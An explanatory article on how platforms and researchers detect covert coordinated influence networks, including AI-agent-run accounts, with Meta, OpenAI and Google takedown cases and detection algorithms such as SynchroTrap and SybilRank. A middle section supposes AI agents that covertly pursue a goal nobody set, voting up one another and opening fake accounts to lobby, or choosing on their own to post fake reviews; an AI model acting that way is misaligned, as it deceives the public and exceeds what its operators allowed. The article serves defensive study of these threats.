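# Detecting covert coordinated influence by AI agents in online and economic systems

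## What is covert coordinated influence, and what makes it hard to detect?

Covert coordinated influence is the use of many accounts that appear to belong to independent people but serve one hidden purpose. The purpose may be political, such as discrediting a candidate, or commercial, such as making a product look popular. AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to post, trade or open accounts with little human direction, can now do much of the work of running such accounts.

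A network that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removed in 2026 had a typical structure. According to Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), its operators were in Israel and ran 215 Facebook accounts, 1,044 Instagram accounts and four Pages (public profiles for organisations). They presented some of these as local news outlets, religious organisations and political activists, for audiences in eight countries. They used clusters of automated accounts to comment on these main accounts' posts, with an AI platform writing comments to fit each post. The comments made the posts look popular and helped them reach more people. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. A French follower reading about the "Islamization" of France could hardly have known that the same people were posting partisan material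 in Togo and anti-government messages in Iran. Meta judged the network to be an influence-for-hire operation, probably with several clients.

Investigators found accounts behind a smear campaign against three candidates in the French municipal elections of March 2026, and probably the operator's country, but did not confirm who the operator or client was. Stargardter and Satter (2026), in *Exclusive-France probes whether Israeli firm BlackCore interfered in local elections, sources say*, reported that French authorities were examining an obscure firm called BlackCore, which they suspected of running at least part of the campaign. Meta confirmed removing a network connected with the campaign but did not say who was responsible. Viginum, the French government's service for detecting foreign digital interference, had spotted the operation in March and called it Rokh Solis. According to IRIS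 (2026), a French research institute, Viginum found technical traces of an Israeli operator, including Hebrew characters in the metadata of some websites, but wrote only that the operation "could" share features with BlackCore's activity.

The Israeli network was an influence operation, meaning an organised effort to shift opinion or decisions while hiding who runs it. It was made up of fake accounts, which misrepresent who controls them, whether a person or a program runs them. A platform's trust-and-safety team finds and acts on such abuse. Computer scientists call the more general technique a Sybil attack, in which one party controls many identities in a system that treats each as a separate participant.

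### The offence and its name

Meta uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for accounts working together to mislead others about who is behind them. The company, then named Facebook, brought the phrase into wide use in 2018. *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (Gleicher, 2018) announced on 31 July that the company had removed 32 Pages and accounts for this offence. In December, Gleicher (2018), the company's head of cybersecurity policy, explained the term alongside a list of takedowns, of which the July one was the earliest.

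The July case already showed the main difficulty, which is that genuine activists may be coordinating with fake accounts without knowing it. One of the fake Pages, "Resisters", created an event for a counter-protest in Washington and recruited the administrators of five legitimate Pages as co-hosts. More than 600 users said they would attend. The real activists were coordinating with one another and, unwittingly, with the fake organisers, but they weren't deceiving anyone. Facebook removed the fake accounts, disabled the event and contacted the administrators of the legitimate Pages.

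Meta has changed the definition several times since. An earlier version applied only to operators who "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". The current rule, Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, drops that condition and reserves the term for particularly sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. A more general rule prohibits cruder deception with fake accounts. *Hoodwinked* (2020), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), described the policy of that time as "somewhat cloaked in mystery". Meta still has a good deal of discretion in deciding which deception counts as sophisticated.

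Under Meta's rule, it does not matter what the accounts post. *Taking Down Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Iran* (Gleicher, 2018) describes operators who posed mostly as US citizens and wrote about race relations and immigration, as many actual citizens do. By contrast, the French state's criteria for foreign digital interference include manifestly inaccurate or misleading content and the involvement of a foreign actor, according to Vie publique, a government information site. A domestic network of fake accounts that posted only true statements would break Meta's rule but fall outside the French definition.

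### Automated, coordinated, deceptive

The phrase "bot network" conflates three properties. An account is automated if software operates it, coordinated if it acts together with other accounts, and deceptive if it misleads others about who is behind it. Each can occur without the others. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) gives the example of a single fake account, which is inauthentic but uncoordinated. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) adds harmfulness as a separate property, since a network can deceive people for a harmless cause and an honest group can do damage.

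Four simple cases show how the properties come apart.

| Case | Automated | Coordinated | Deceptive | Coordinated inauthentic behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan club posting in unison | No | Yes | No | No |
| Disclosed customer-service bot | Yes | No | No | No |
| One person with two fake accounts | No | Barely | Yes | Probably not, but still a breach |
| A thousand AI personas run by one firm, posing as separate people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

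Fan clubs are difficult for a detector because several thousand members posting the same slogan within the same minute leave a much stronger trace of coordination than a careful influence operation does, even though the members are exactly who they appear to be. A customer-service bot run on fifty accounts would also not count as covert influence, provided that each account carried the firm's name. Honest coordination can still break other rules. The Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021) reported that Facebook had shut down large parts of a German conspiracy network under a new policy that did not require accounts to be inauthentic.

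Two fake accounts are plainly deceptive, but it is doubtful whether they count as coordinated. The 2020 study of the UK election raises the question of how many organised accounts it takes for coordination to be meaningful, and there is no agreed number. The thousand personas are objectionable because the firm presents them as separate people. If it labelled each one as an AI character run by the firm, they would be just as automated and coordinated, but they would no longer deceive people about who was speaking.

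Mistakes about these properties affect real users. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reports that a Meta vice-president first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said that Meta's systems had detected a tool based on Claude, an AI model, reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, and that automated protections had wrongly acted on it. The coalition was using automation and exists to organise people, but its account was what it claimed to be.

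Platforms can measure coordination far more easily than deception. A coordination signal is a measurable trace that accounts are linked, such as using the same device, sharing the same links or acting at the same time. An analyst needs a baseline, the behaviour expected of independent, genuine users, to judge whether a similarity is suspicious. Football supporters all post when a goal is scored, for example, so simultaneous posts at that moment are weak evidence of coordination. By making many such comparisons, the analyst can build a similarity network, a graph that joins accounts whose behaviour is more alike than chance would explain.

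Such a graph shows who acts together but not why. In 2020, the study of the UK election found no reports of success in automatically separating authentic from inauthentic coordination. Five years later, *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* still described results on that problem as limited, in contrast to the good results for detecting coordination itself.

### Who set the goal?

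When the accounts are AI agents, it is also uncertain where the coordination came from. In the familiar case, people direct the agents. The Israeli network worked this way, as did an earlier Russian one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024) announced a search of 968 accounts in the Russian network, which it called an AI-enhanced bot farm. More recently, The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* summarised a New York Times investigation into groups in China, Iran and Israel that had used open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous bots.

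Agents may also pursue a goal nobody gave them. Suppose a firm deploys three hundred agents to answer product questions on a forum. Without instruction, they start voting up one another's answers, then open new accounts to argue against a proposed limit on automated posting. These agents would have a hidden goal, an aim that steers an agent's actions and is concealed from the people it deals with, its overseers, or both. In this example, neither the firm nor the public knows the goal, whereas when people direct the agents, the overseers know it and only the public does not.

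The forum's trust-and-safety team could not easily tell which of these it was looking at. It would see a cluster of accounts on the same servers, active at related times and supporting the same position. The firm would have given any instructions to its agents on computers that the forum does not control, so the team could not easily check whether there were any.

The remedy nevertheless depends on whether a human operator ordered the behaviour. If one did, a platform can remove the accounts, publish what it knows and refer the matter to the police, though the operator will often come back. Meta writes of its own enforcement that disruption displaces threats and "rarely eliminates them". If nobody ordered the behaviour, there may be no culprit to deter, and the firm that deployed the agents can help the investigation, because it holds their instructions and logs and has reason to want them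 stopped. The fault may also lie in the underlying model, in which case other customers' agents could share it, and the model's developer has to find and correct the cause. That is harder with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on private hardware, because the developer cannot recall copies already in use.

In mixed cases, a person sets the goal and the agent chooses to deceive. For example, a client may ask an agent only to improve a restaurant's reputation, and the agent may decide on its own to post fake reviews. Existing rules fit such cases poorly. Meta's current policy covers networks "controlled by the same individual or individuals", which assumes that a person is in control. The company also limits its threat reporting to the adversarial use of AI and generally leaves out unintended behaviour by AI systems, so its reports are a poor source of evidence about agents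 pursuing their own goals.

### Rare offenders and false alarms

Even a detector that rarely errs can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags, because so few accounts are coordinated. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts are coordinated, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 950 coordinated accounts and 9,990 others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
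|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Genuine | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of coordinated accounts that the detector catches, here 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine accounts that it wrongly flags, here 1%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are coordinated, here 950 out of 10,940, or 8.7%. If the platform suspended every flagged account, it would remove more than ten genuine users for each coordinated account.

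In general, if a fraction *p* of accounts is coordinated, the recall is *r* and the false-positive rate is *f*, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, better recall hardly improves precision. In the example, perfect recall would raise precision only to 9.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%. Searching where coordinated accounts are common also helps. If one in ten accounts in a pool were coordinated, the original detector would reach a precision of 91%, which is a good reason to start from a lead instead of scanning everyone.

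A second test can also help. If it had the same error rates as the original detector and their mistakes were unrelated, about 900 coordinated accounts and 100 genuine ones would fail both tests, for a precision of 90%. That is a strong assumption, because a fan club posting in unison would fail tests of both timing and wording for the same innocent reason.

Published error rates depend on the denominator. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, Meta estimated that about one in ten removals was a mistake, and that these mistakes amounted to less than one in 1,000 of all pieces of content produced. Both figures cover the removal of individual posts and other content, not the detection of networks. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta reported quarterly output of hundreds of billions of pieces, and a ceiling of 0.1% allows up to a hundred million wrongful removals for every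 hundred billion.

The worked example also assumes that exactly 1,000 accounts are coordinated. No platform has this kind of ground truth, meaning certain knowledge of which accounts are coordinated. Reviewers can estimate precision by examining a sample of flagged accounts, though they may misjudge some of them. Recall is much harder to estimate because it depends on how many coordinated accounts nobody noticed. Facebook uncovered the 2018 network partly because an account already linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts around the 2016 US election, had been an administrator of the "Resisters" Page for seven minutes. Operators who avoided that mistake would be missing from the records, and a detector tested only on known cases could score well while overlooking them.

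### Reviews, trades and bids

Economic systems rely on the same assumption of independence. A product's average rating is informative if each review comes from a separate customer, and a high volume of trading suggests wide interest in an asset if the buyers and sellers are different parties. One owner with many accounts can fake both the ratings and the volume. A wash trade, for example, is a trade between accounts under common control, which creates volume without a real change of ownership. In an auction, the bidders may be separate firms that have secretly agreed who will win, so supervisors have to detect an agreement rather than a common owner. They use collusion screens, which are statistical tests that flag prices or bids unlikely under competition. These screens can also flag honest firms, since airlines that aren't colluding may all raise their fares in the same week when the price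 of oil jumps.

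## How do platform investigators find and remove a network?

Unlike outside researchers, a platform's investigators can see the devices, logins and payments behind an account. They study these records closely only in difficult cases and leave most fake accounts to automated systems. According to openparliament.ca, a Meta representative told Canadian parliamentarians that the company had disabled more than two billion fake accounts so far that year and had found over 99% of them before any user reported them. That percentage doesn't count the fake accounts Meta missed. Specialists look for the sophisticated operations that get past the automated systems, and engineers use what the specialists learn to build the next version of those systems.

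### From the first lead to the operators' return

In March 2026, Meta described an Iranian network of 294 Instagram accounts, eight Facebook accounts and two Pages aimed at Americans. The case went through every stage of a platform investigation. The operators began on X in 2024 and reached Meta's platforms in the summer of 2025, according to The Record's *Iranian influence operation using fake personas to deceive US Instagram users disrupted* (2026). Meta caught them in late 2025.

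The first lead came from inside the company. Meta credits both its automated systems and an internal investigation into suspicious activity in the region, but does not explain how the two were connected. Other cases start with a tip. Information from another technology company led Meta to a network run by the Pakistani military's public relations wing, and an American centre that fights elder fraud supplied email addresses that led to more than 2,000 scam accounts. Meta also takes leads from governments, but investigates them independently before acting. This is sensible because a government may want its critics removed. User reports are less useful against covert operations because people seldom report an account that has fooled them. Donors to fake charities, for instance, often never learn they were cheated.

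Investigators next work outwards from the accounts they know, looking for others that share a device, an administrator or a habit. The Iranian operators had made this harder by using clean devices, which have never been linked to known accounts, and proxies, which are relay computers that hide where a connection comes from. Meta combined the technical links that remained with patterns of behaviour. A few "creator" accounts, posing as people such as an American political scientist and an Albanian cartoonist, posted original material. A larger ring of "amplifiers" liked, shared and commented on it. If an amplifier mostly promotes the same few creators, investigators can find them through its activity.

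Investigators who followed such routes too eagerly would include innocent people. The creators often reshared posts by real pro-Palestinian figures and tagged them in the hope of a response. An investigator who treated every interaction as a link would have added those figures to the network.

Investigators may trace a network only to a country, or they may also name an organisation or client behind it. Meta linked this network to individuals in Iran and named no employer. In the same report, it attributed another network, with high confidence, to Ruposters, a news aggregator in Moscow. Meta's August 2026 report describes a harder case, a network that originated in France and Spain and addressed audiences in France and seven African countries. Meta linked it to foreign freelancers who were probably working for Russians trying to hide the network's origin, so the operators' true location would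 have pointed to the wrong country.

Meta then removes the network's accounts as a group. Removing them one at a time would give the operators time to change their methods and move to spare accounts. Some operators prepare for removal anyway. For example, a network run from Iran and aimed at Azerbaijan kept accounts in reserve.

The Iranian operators who had targeted Americans soon came back with accounts that took less effort to run. They gave up elaborate personas and original posts, and mostly wrote comments. Some of the new accounts joined conversations about protests inside Iran, while others posed as Americans and lay dormant, probably for later use. Automated systems removed some of these accounts, and staff removed the others they had linked to the operation. Removed networks often return. In December, TikTok (2024) reported removing over 70,000 accounts for covert influence since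 January, including tens of thousands from operations that were trying to re-establish themselves.

Meta says it caught the Iranian operation early and that real communities hardly engaged with it. About 41,000 accounts were already following the operation's Instagram personas, though outsiders cannot tell how many of those followers were people.

### What the platform's records prove

Each type of record can connect accounts, and each has innocent explanations.

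| Record | What a match suggests | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Device | The same person or team uses the accounts | A family computer, an internet café or a second-hand phone |
| Network address | The accounts connect from the same place | A mobile carrier or university with many users behind one address |
| Registration pattern | One script or supplier created the accounts | A school class signing up together |
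| Payment details | One party pays for the accounts' advertising | An agency paying on behalf of unrelated clients |
| Page administrator | One team controls several Pages | A freelancer with many customers |
| Advertising account | The same campaign is using several Pages | A marketing firm reusing its designs |
| Login times | The operators work the same shifts | Ordinary working hours in one time zone |

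A match between accounts is stronger evidence of a connection when fewer unrelated people would share it. Two accounts on a home router that serves four people are probably connected, even if their owners are only siblings, but two accounts on a carrier's IP address that serves several thousand customers may well belong to strangers. Several matches can also have one innocent cause. For example, staff who share a charity's office may match on device, IP address and login times.

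When accounts share devices, the scale of the sharing can rule out an innocent explanation. In August, Meta reported removing more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated images to find victims for gift-card fraud. The accounts appeared to come from many countries, but a small number of devices connected to a disproportionate share of them, too many for a household or internet café to explain. Meta traced the core of the network to people in Nigeria.

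Skilled operators try to leave no such overlaps. Another Iranian network in the August report targeted Nigeria and South Africa, and to a lesser extent Kenya, Ethiopia and Sudan. It had 23 Facebook accounts, 13 Pages, 11 Instagram accounts and one Group. The operators posed as nurses, researchers and women's rights advocates, using pictures of local people overlaid with activist symbols. They connected through proxies and used clean devices to keep the accounts' technical records apart. Meta still found links to people in Iran, though it does not describe them. To make their posts look popular, the operators also had their own fake accounts comment on them. Each comment left a visible connection between two accounts, which proxies could not hide.

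Using a proxy can also look suspicious in itself. A third Iranian network had 31 Instagram accounts and four Facebook accounts that posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities. The accounts connected only through proxies or hosting companies in the United States and Canada, whereas a real student would usually connect from home or by phone. But many honest people use a virtual private network (VPN), which relays their traffic in much the same way, so connecting like this is weak evidence on its own.

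Advertising payments leave a financial trail, but operators can disguise that too. A Chinese network aimed at Taiwan spent about $15,000 on advertising, mostly in Hong Kong dollars, Chinese yuan and Taiwanese dollars, and Meta thought this was probably an attempt to look legitimate. Page administrator records can also mislead investigators. One Russian network ran Pages through compromised accounts, so the administrator on record might have been a hacking victim. Meta has described other Russian operators using freelance social media managers who did not know what they were part of.

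Login times are probably the weakest of these signals for attribution. Moscow, Istanbul and Nairobi share a time zone, and a scheduling tool can post at any hour. An unusual action that several accounts take together is more informative. Before the 2026 Hungarian election, Russian operators renamed dormant Pages, some created months earlier, all at once just before starting their campaign. Unrelated owners would have had little reason to rename their Pages at the same time.

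### Why Meta judges behaviour

Covert operators often post material that would be unobjectionable from anyone else. One Russian network promoted authentic Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, while running surveys to find out whether Americans viewed him positively. The network concealed the identities behind the accounts that promoted the articles, but Meta could not have removed the articles themselves as false.

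Judging behaviour also spares Meta from deciding which political opinions to allow. The August report covers a network from Ukraine and Bulgaria that supported Ukraine's military and attacked politicians it considered pro-Russian. Meta removed the network's 72 Facebook accounts and 16 Instagram accounts under the same policy it applies to Russian networks. TikTok also looks at how accounts behave and the technical links between them, because influence operations often avoid posts that would break its rules on their own. Better writing does not hide these links. Meta found generative AI in every influence network it reported in August, and it still credits behavioural and technical signals for finding them.

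Content is still useful as evidence. Identical text across supposedly unrelated accounts may be a sign of coordination, and awkward phrasing may hint at the author's language.

Meta's fraud investigators examined about 575,000 Facebook accounts that people, mostly in Pakistan, had created in bursts and left dormant. Meta believes the creators were ageing the accounts for later use in scams, since older accounts look more trustworthy. The accounts had few posts or connections, so ordinary classifiers had almost nothing to analyse.

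Meta identified the fake accounts partly by their names, which a program had apparently assembled from Hindi characters without regard for how the language works. Some were unpronounceable strings of repeated consonants. Traces from registration also distinguished the accounts from genuine sign-ups, and Meta removed them before anyone used them. But the method depended on a careless mistake. A supplier that copied names from a real directory would have left only the registration traces.

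### Tips between companies

No company could see all of the International Burke Institute, a fake think tank that claimed to be in Israel. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, found it while investigating AI-generated social media posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who wrote their requests in Russian and told the model to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. They connected through VPNs because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia.

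Meta found its part of the network after reviewing information from OpenAI. It removed seven Facebook accounts, nine Pages and eight Instagram accounts. The operators had invented analysts, journalists and former government employees, and gave them matching AI-generated photographs and videos. They also made up a "Burke Sovereignty Index", which supposedly measured each country's independence, to argue that some countries were losing sovereignty to the United States, NATO and the European Union. They paid about $6,400 for advertising, mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Paying in quetzales is odd for an institute in Israel, but it is also weak evidence of a link to Russia.

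Anyone could have checked much of the institute's website. OpenAI sampled 36 articles linked to its supposed experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The site attributed one, on migration policy, to an Australian professor of food science. An article about Germany mentioned "the Svetofor coalition", apparently because a translation program had left the Russian word for "traffic light" untranslated. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the site listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

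The operation's reach also looked different in the two companies' records. About 200 accounts followed its Facebook Pages and about 200 more followed it on Instagram. OpenAI found that the same operators were involved with Telegram channels that generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each but only sometimes promoted the institute. Even with both sets of records, part of the attribution is unsettled. A handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

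Social media platforms also send tips to AI companies. Meta told OpenAI about a Russian network of 37 Facebook accounts and 29 Pages aimed at sub-Saharan Africa, and OpenAI then found and removed the operators' accounts on its own services.

Companies can share routine traces, called threat indicators, without explaining a whole case. An indicator may be a web domain, an account name or a pattern of behaviour that another defender can search for. Meta publishes indicators from its influence cases on GitHub, a public site for sharing code and data. It also exchanges information with more than 95 partners in its work on fraud.

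Domains are particularly useful indicators because operators often send readers from several platforms to the same website. When Meta traced more than 10,000 domains that imitated parcel-delivery services in Taiwan, it found thousands of other accounts and assets promoting the same scam. But indicators go out of date. The scammers registered slightly altered addresses as quickly as defenders blocked the old ones, so Meta had to start looking for suspicious registrations before they were used.

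### How Doppelganger changed under pressure

Meta has been removing Doppelganger, a Russian influence campaign, since 2022. It attributes the campaign to the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company. By late 2024 the operators had built no audience and were relying on volume, running advertisements with an image, a few words on it and no link to a website. Meta says its automated systems typically block these advertisements before anyone sees them.

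In late January 2026 the activity suddenly stopped. It resumed in March with the same methods and a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. In late May the operators went back to targeting France and Germany, but no longer targeted Israel.

Meanwhile, the organisations behind Doppelganger had started smaller campaigns with different methods. The Social Design Agency ran 21 accounts and Pages that promoted supposed local news outlets in the EU and Ukraine. ANO Dialog, founded by the Moscow city government, ran a network of 51 that supported the Strong Armenia party around the Armenian parliamentary election in June. ANO Dialog also coordinated a network of 144 that ran opinion surveys with leading questions in several countries, including Moldova, and advertised the results as if they were trustworthy statistics.

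Meta connected ANO Dialog with Doppelganger partly because both had used the same contractor and similar chains of web redirects. The shared contractor is better evidence because anyone can copy the redirects, but a contractor may also serve unrelated clients. The US Department of Justice had already linked ANO Dialog to the campaign's early infrastructure.

Meta argues that steady pressure forces operators to keep changing, which lowers the quality of their work and reduces its reach. The Armenian network does not fit this argument well. The Doppelganger advertisements had built no audience, whereas this network had about 9,600 followers on its Pages and 10,400 on Instagram, with some possible overlap. Its operators also made AI-generated videos that matched their personas' profile photographs. Pressure may have pushed the organisations towards fewer and better accounts, but they may also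 have followed the election calendar or had new instructions from a client. Meta does not explain the pause in January, and its public evidence is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (January 2025) examined political advertising by the Social Design Agency and questioned Meta's ability to detect even a well-known campaign by a sanctioned organisation. Meta's systems may have improved since. Even if Meta blocked the advertisements, that would address only part of the problem. *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found Doppelganger and a related operation using nine languages on four platforms, including X, where they had thousands of accounts.

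### What outsiders can check

Platforms publish very different amounts of detail about their removals. Meta usually gives the number of accounts and followers, the advertising spend and a description of the operators' methods. Google's entries are often two sentences long. A typical entry in Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) reports that the company terminated 49 YouTube channels that posted in English and Zulu in support of a South African political party. The entry doesn't name the party or a country of origin, and gives no evidence. Of the 34 entries for April, 13 name no country of origin. Google credits some outside leads, including two from DFRLab and one from Meta in May.

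TikTok began publishing separate reports on influence operations in May 2024. The Boston Globe (2024) noted that most of the operations TikTok had reported dismantling that year came from the same country as their audience. TikTok later moved to monthly reports, while Meta has reported less often. Meta's list of its own publications (Meta, 2026) shows quarterly threat reports up to May 2025 and only two in the following twelve months.

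These differences make totals hard to compare. Since it began reporting, Meta has found networks originating in 81 countries and targeting at least 135. The United States was the most frequent target, followed by Ukraine and France. Russia was the most frequent source, with 53 networks, followed by Iran with 41 and China with 14. But Meta counts each network once, whatever its size. In May 2026, Google removed 5,090 YouTube channels in a single continuing investigation into activity linked to China, which Meta's method might count as only one network. A country can also rank low because its operators are good at avoiding detection.

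Outsiders can test some defences. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre, bought fake engagement on several platforms to see how much would arrive. On Instagram, the sellers delivered 340% of the expected number of comments on advertisements after 72 hours. They delivered about a quarter of the order on X, about a fifth on YouTube and none on TikTok. The researchers know which engagement they bought, so they have the ground truth that takedown reports lack. But the test measures resistance to a cheap commercial service, and a platform that resists one could still miss a patient operator with carefully built personas.

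Researchers can also check the public traces of a particular case, such as the Burke Institute's copied articles. They can search other platforms for the domains that Meta publishes. Vetted researchers can use Meta's Influence Operations Research Archive to study content from removed networks that was public before the removal.

Outside researchers cannot inspect the device records, payments and logins that Meta used to attribute a network to a country or company. Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, wrote that Meta's reports "make some of the strongest attributions in the field", according to CSET's *Old Meets New in Online Influence*. Yet readers have to take the decisive evidence for those attributions largely on trust. The archive also leaves out accounts that Meta investigated but left alone. Without those accounts and the private records, researchers cannot work out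 how often Meta mistakes a genuine group for a covert network.

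## How do algorithms infer coordination from behaviour?

Outside researchers can often see what accounts post and when. Algorithms can search this public activity for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent. Platforms run similar searches on fuller data that includes their private records. The results depend heavily on how alike the analyst expects independent users to be.

### From shared posts to clusters

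*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) described a general method for building similarity networks. The analyst guesses how a group might be working and chooses a trace that would reveal it, such as shared links, reposts, hashtags or posting times. A group paid to promote one website, for instance, would probably share many of the same links. The analyst then records how often each account used each item in a table, with a row for each account and a column for each item. Comparing two rows gives a similarity score, which sets the strength of the tie between the two accounts. Finally, the analyst drops the weak ties and looks for groups of accounts connected by the rest.

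Sharing a rare item is better evidence of a connection than sharing a popular one. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 accounts and five posts. One post is popular, and 800 accounts shared it. Only four accounts shared each of the other posts. Three of the accounts look like this:

| Account | Popular post | Rare post 1 | Rare post 2 | Rare post 3 | Rare post 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
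| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two rows. The analyst multiplies the rows column by column, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the two rows' lengths. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 1 for accounts that shared the same items in the same proportions and 0 for accounts that shared none of the same items.

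Ana and Ben have identical rows, so they score 1. Ana and Carla have only the popular post in common. Each row has a length of √3, which gives them

1 / (√3 × √3) = 1/3.

A score of one third is high for two people whose only link is a post that 80% of the accounts shared. To correct for this, the analyst multiplies each entry by a rarity weight, ln(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that shared the item.

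- Popular post: ln(1,000/800) = 0.223
- Each rare post: ln(1,000/4) = 5.521

Ana and Ben still score 1, because their rows are still identical. Ana and Carla now score

0.223² / (0.223² + 5.521² + 5.521²) = 0.0498 / 61.02 ≈ 0.0008.

The result depends somewhat on the exact formula for the weights. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) used ln(1 + *N*/*n*), which would give Ana and Carla about 0.011, thirteen times higher but still close to zero.

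Even with rarity weights, popular posts can produce misleading matches. In the example, at most 16 accounts can have shared a rare post, so at least 784 shared only the popular one. Any two of these have identical rows and score 1 whatever the weight, so ordinary behaviour produces more than 300,000 perfect matches. Analysts therefore leave out accounts with too little activity to judge. When Pacheco and colleagues compared reposts, they dropped accounts with fewer than ten.

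That study looked at 11,669 Twitter accounts discussing the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation in Syria that was a target of disinformation. The researchers kept only the strongest 0.5% of ties between accounts. Among the clusters they highlighted, one reposted messages supporting the White Helmets and another reposted messages attacking them. The method could not show whether either cluster was deceptive.

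The last two steps also have weaknesses. Keeping the strongest 0.5% of ties always leaves some ties, even when every account acts independently. And the simplest way of identifying clusters, which Pacheco and colleagues used, groups two accounts together if any chain of ties connects them. A genuine user with one strong tie to a covert network would join its cluster, and could bring in friends who have no direct tie to the network. The researchers recommended inspecting suspicious clusters by hand.

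### Acting at the same time

The timing of posts can itself be evidence of coordination. Pacheco and colleagues also looked for pump-and-dump schemes, in which fraudsters talk up a cheap asset and sell it once the price rises. They divided two years of tweets into half-hour intervals and compared accounts by the intervals in which they posted. They found clusters of accounts promoting cryptocurrencies, and the prices of three coins rose after bursts of synchronised tweets. Other clusters were spam or coordinated advertising on other subjects.

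Short intervals miss coordinated accounts that act a little apart, but long ones match unrelated accounts. Fixed intervals can also separate posts that are close in time. With half-hour intervals, posts at 12:29 and 12:31 fall into different intervals, while posts at 12:01 and 12:29 fall into the same one. Accidental matches are less likely if the accounts must also act on the same item. According to *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021), Giglietto and colleagues linked accounts only if they shared the same web address within a limited time.

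Facebook was using this combination on a large scale by 2014. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which the company ran on Facebook page likes, app installations, photo uploads and logins, and on Instagram follows. The system matched two accounts' actions if they happened within a set time of each other and had the same target or came from the same IP address. It then divided the number of matches by the total number of actions the two accounts had taken, counting each matched pair once. If one account took ten actions, the other took eight and six of them matched, the score would be 6 / (10 + 8 − 6) = 0.5. The system put accounts in the same cluster if their scores over about a week were high enough.

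In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff checked a random sample and confirmed that over 99% of the accounts were malicious. About 1.9 million of them had escaped the company's other defences, partly because no other system was dedicated to monitoring app installations and photo uploads. Many of the accounts belonged to real people. Of the accounts caught installing rogue apps, 43% had been compromised through malware and 21% through tricks such as password theft, while 29% were fake.

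To avoid false alarms, Facebook ignored clusters of fewer than 200 accounts. This would have excluded the 35-account Iranian network that posed as American students and activists. The high precision therefore applies to big, crude campaigns, and the study could not determine how many smaller ones it missed.

The paper also gives an upper limit on how much an attacker could do undetected by spreading actions out over time. But for a week divided into one-hour windows, the formula allows around 10⁴⁹ accounts per target or IP address, so the limit has no practical effect. The attackers' real limits were economic, because they had few machines and their customers wanted a certain number of likes by a certain date. A patient operator with many internet connections would have neither problem.

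### Who is connected to whom

Other methods use accounts' friendships instead of their behaviour. Fake accounts can easily befriend one another, but each friendship with a real person takes some effort. If there are few such friendships, the fake accounts form a cluster that is only sparsely connected to the rest of the network.

Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, used this idea in a system called SybilRank. Staff first check a few accounts by hand, and the system divides a fixed amount of "trust" among those that are genuine. At each step, every account splits its trust equally among its friends and receives a share from each of them. If deg(*u*) is the number of friends *u* has, the trust of account *v* after step *i* is

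T*ᵢ*(*v*) = sum of T*ᵢ*₋₁(*u*) / deg(*u*) over all friends *u* of *v*.

This is equivalent to a random walk that starts at a verified account and moves to a random friend at each step. SybilRank stops the walk early, after a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the number of accounts. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, so that accounts with many friends gain no advantage, and ranks the accounts by the result.

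Cao and colleagues illustrate the process with five genuine accounts, four fake ones and a single friendship between the two groups. They start with 648 units of trust on two genuine accounts.

| | After four steps | If the walk never stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Total trust of the five genuine accounts | 550 | 351 |
| Total trust of the four fake accounts | 98 | 297 |
| Trust per friend, genuine accounts | 30 to 48 | 27 |
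| Trust per friend, fake accounts | 5 to 18 | 27 |

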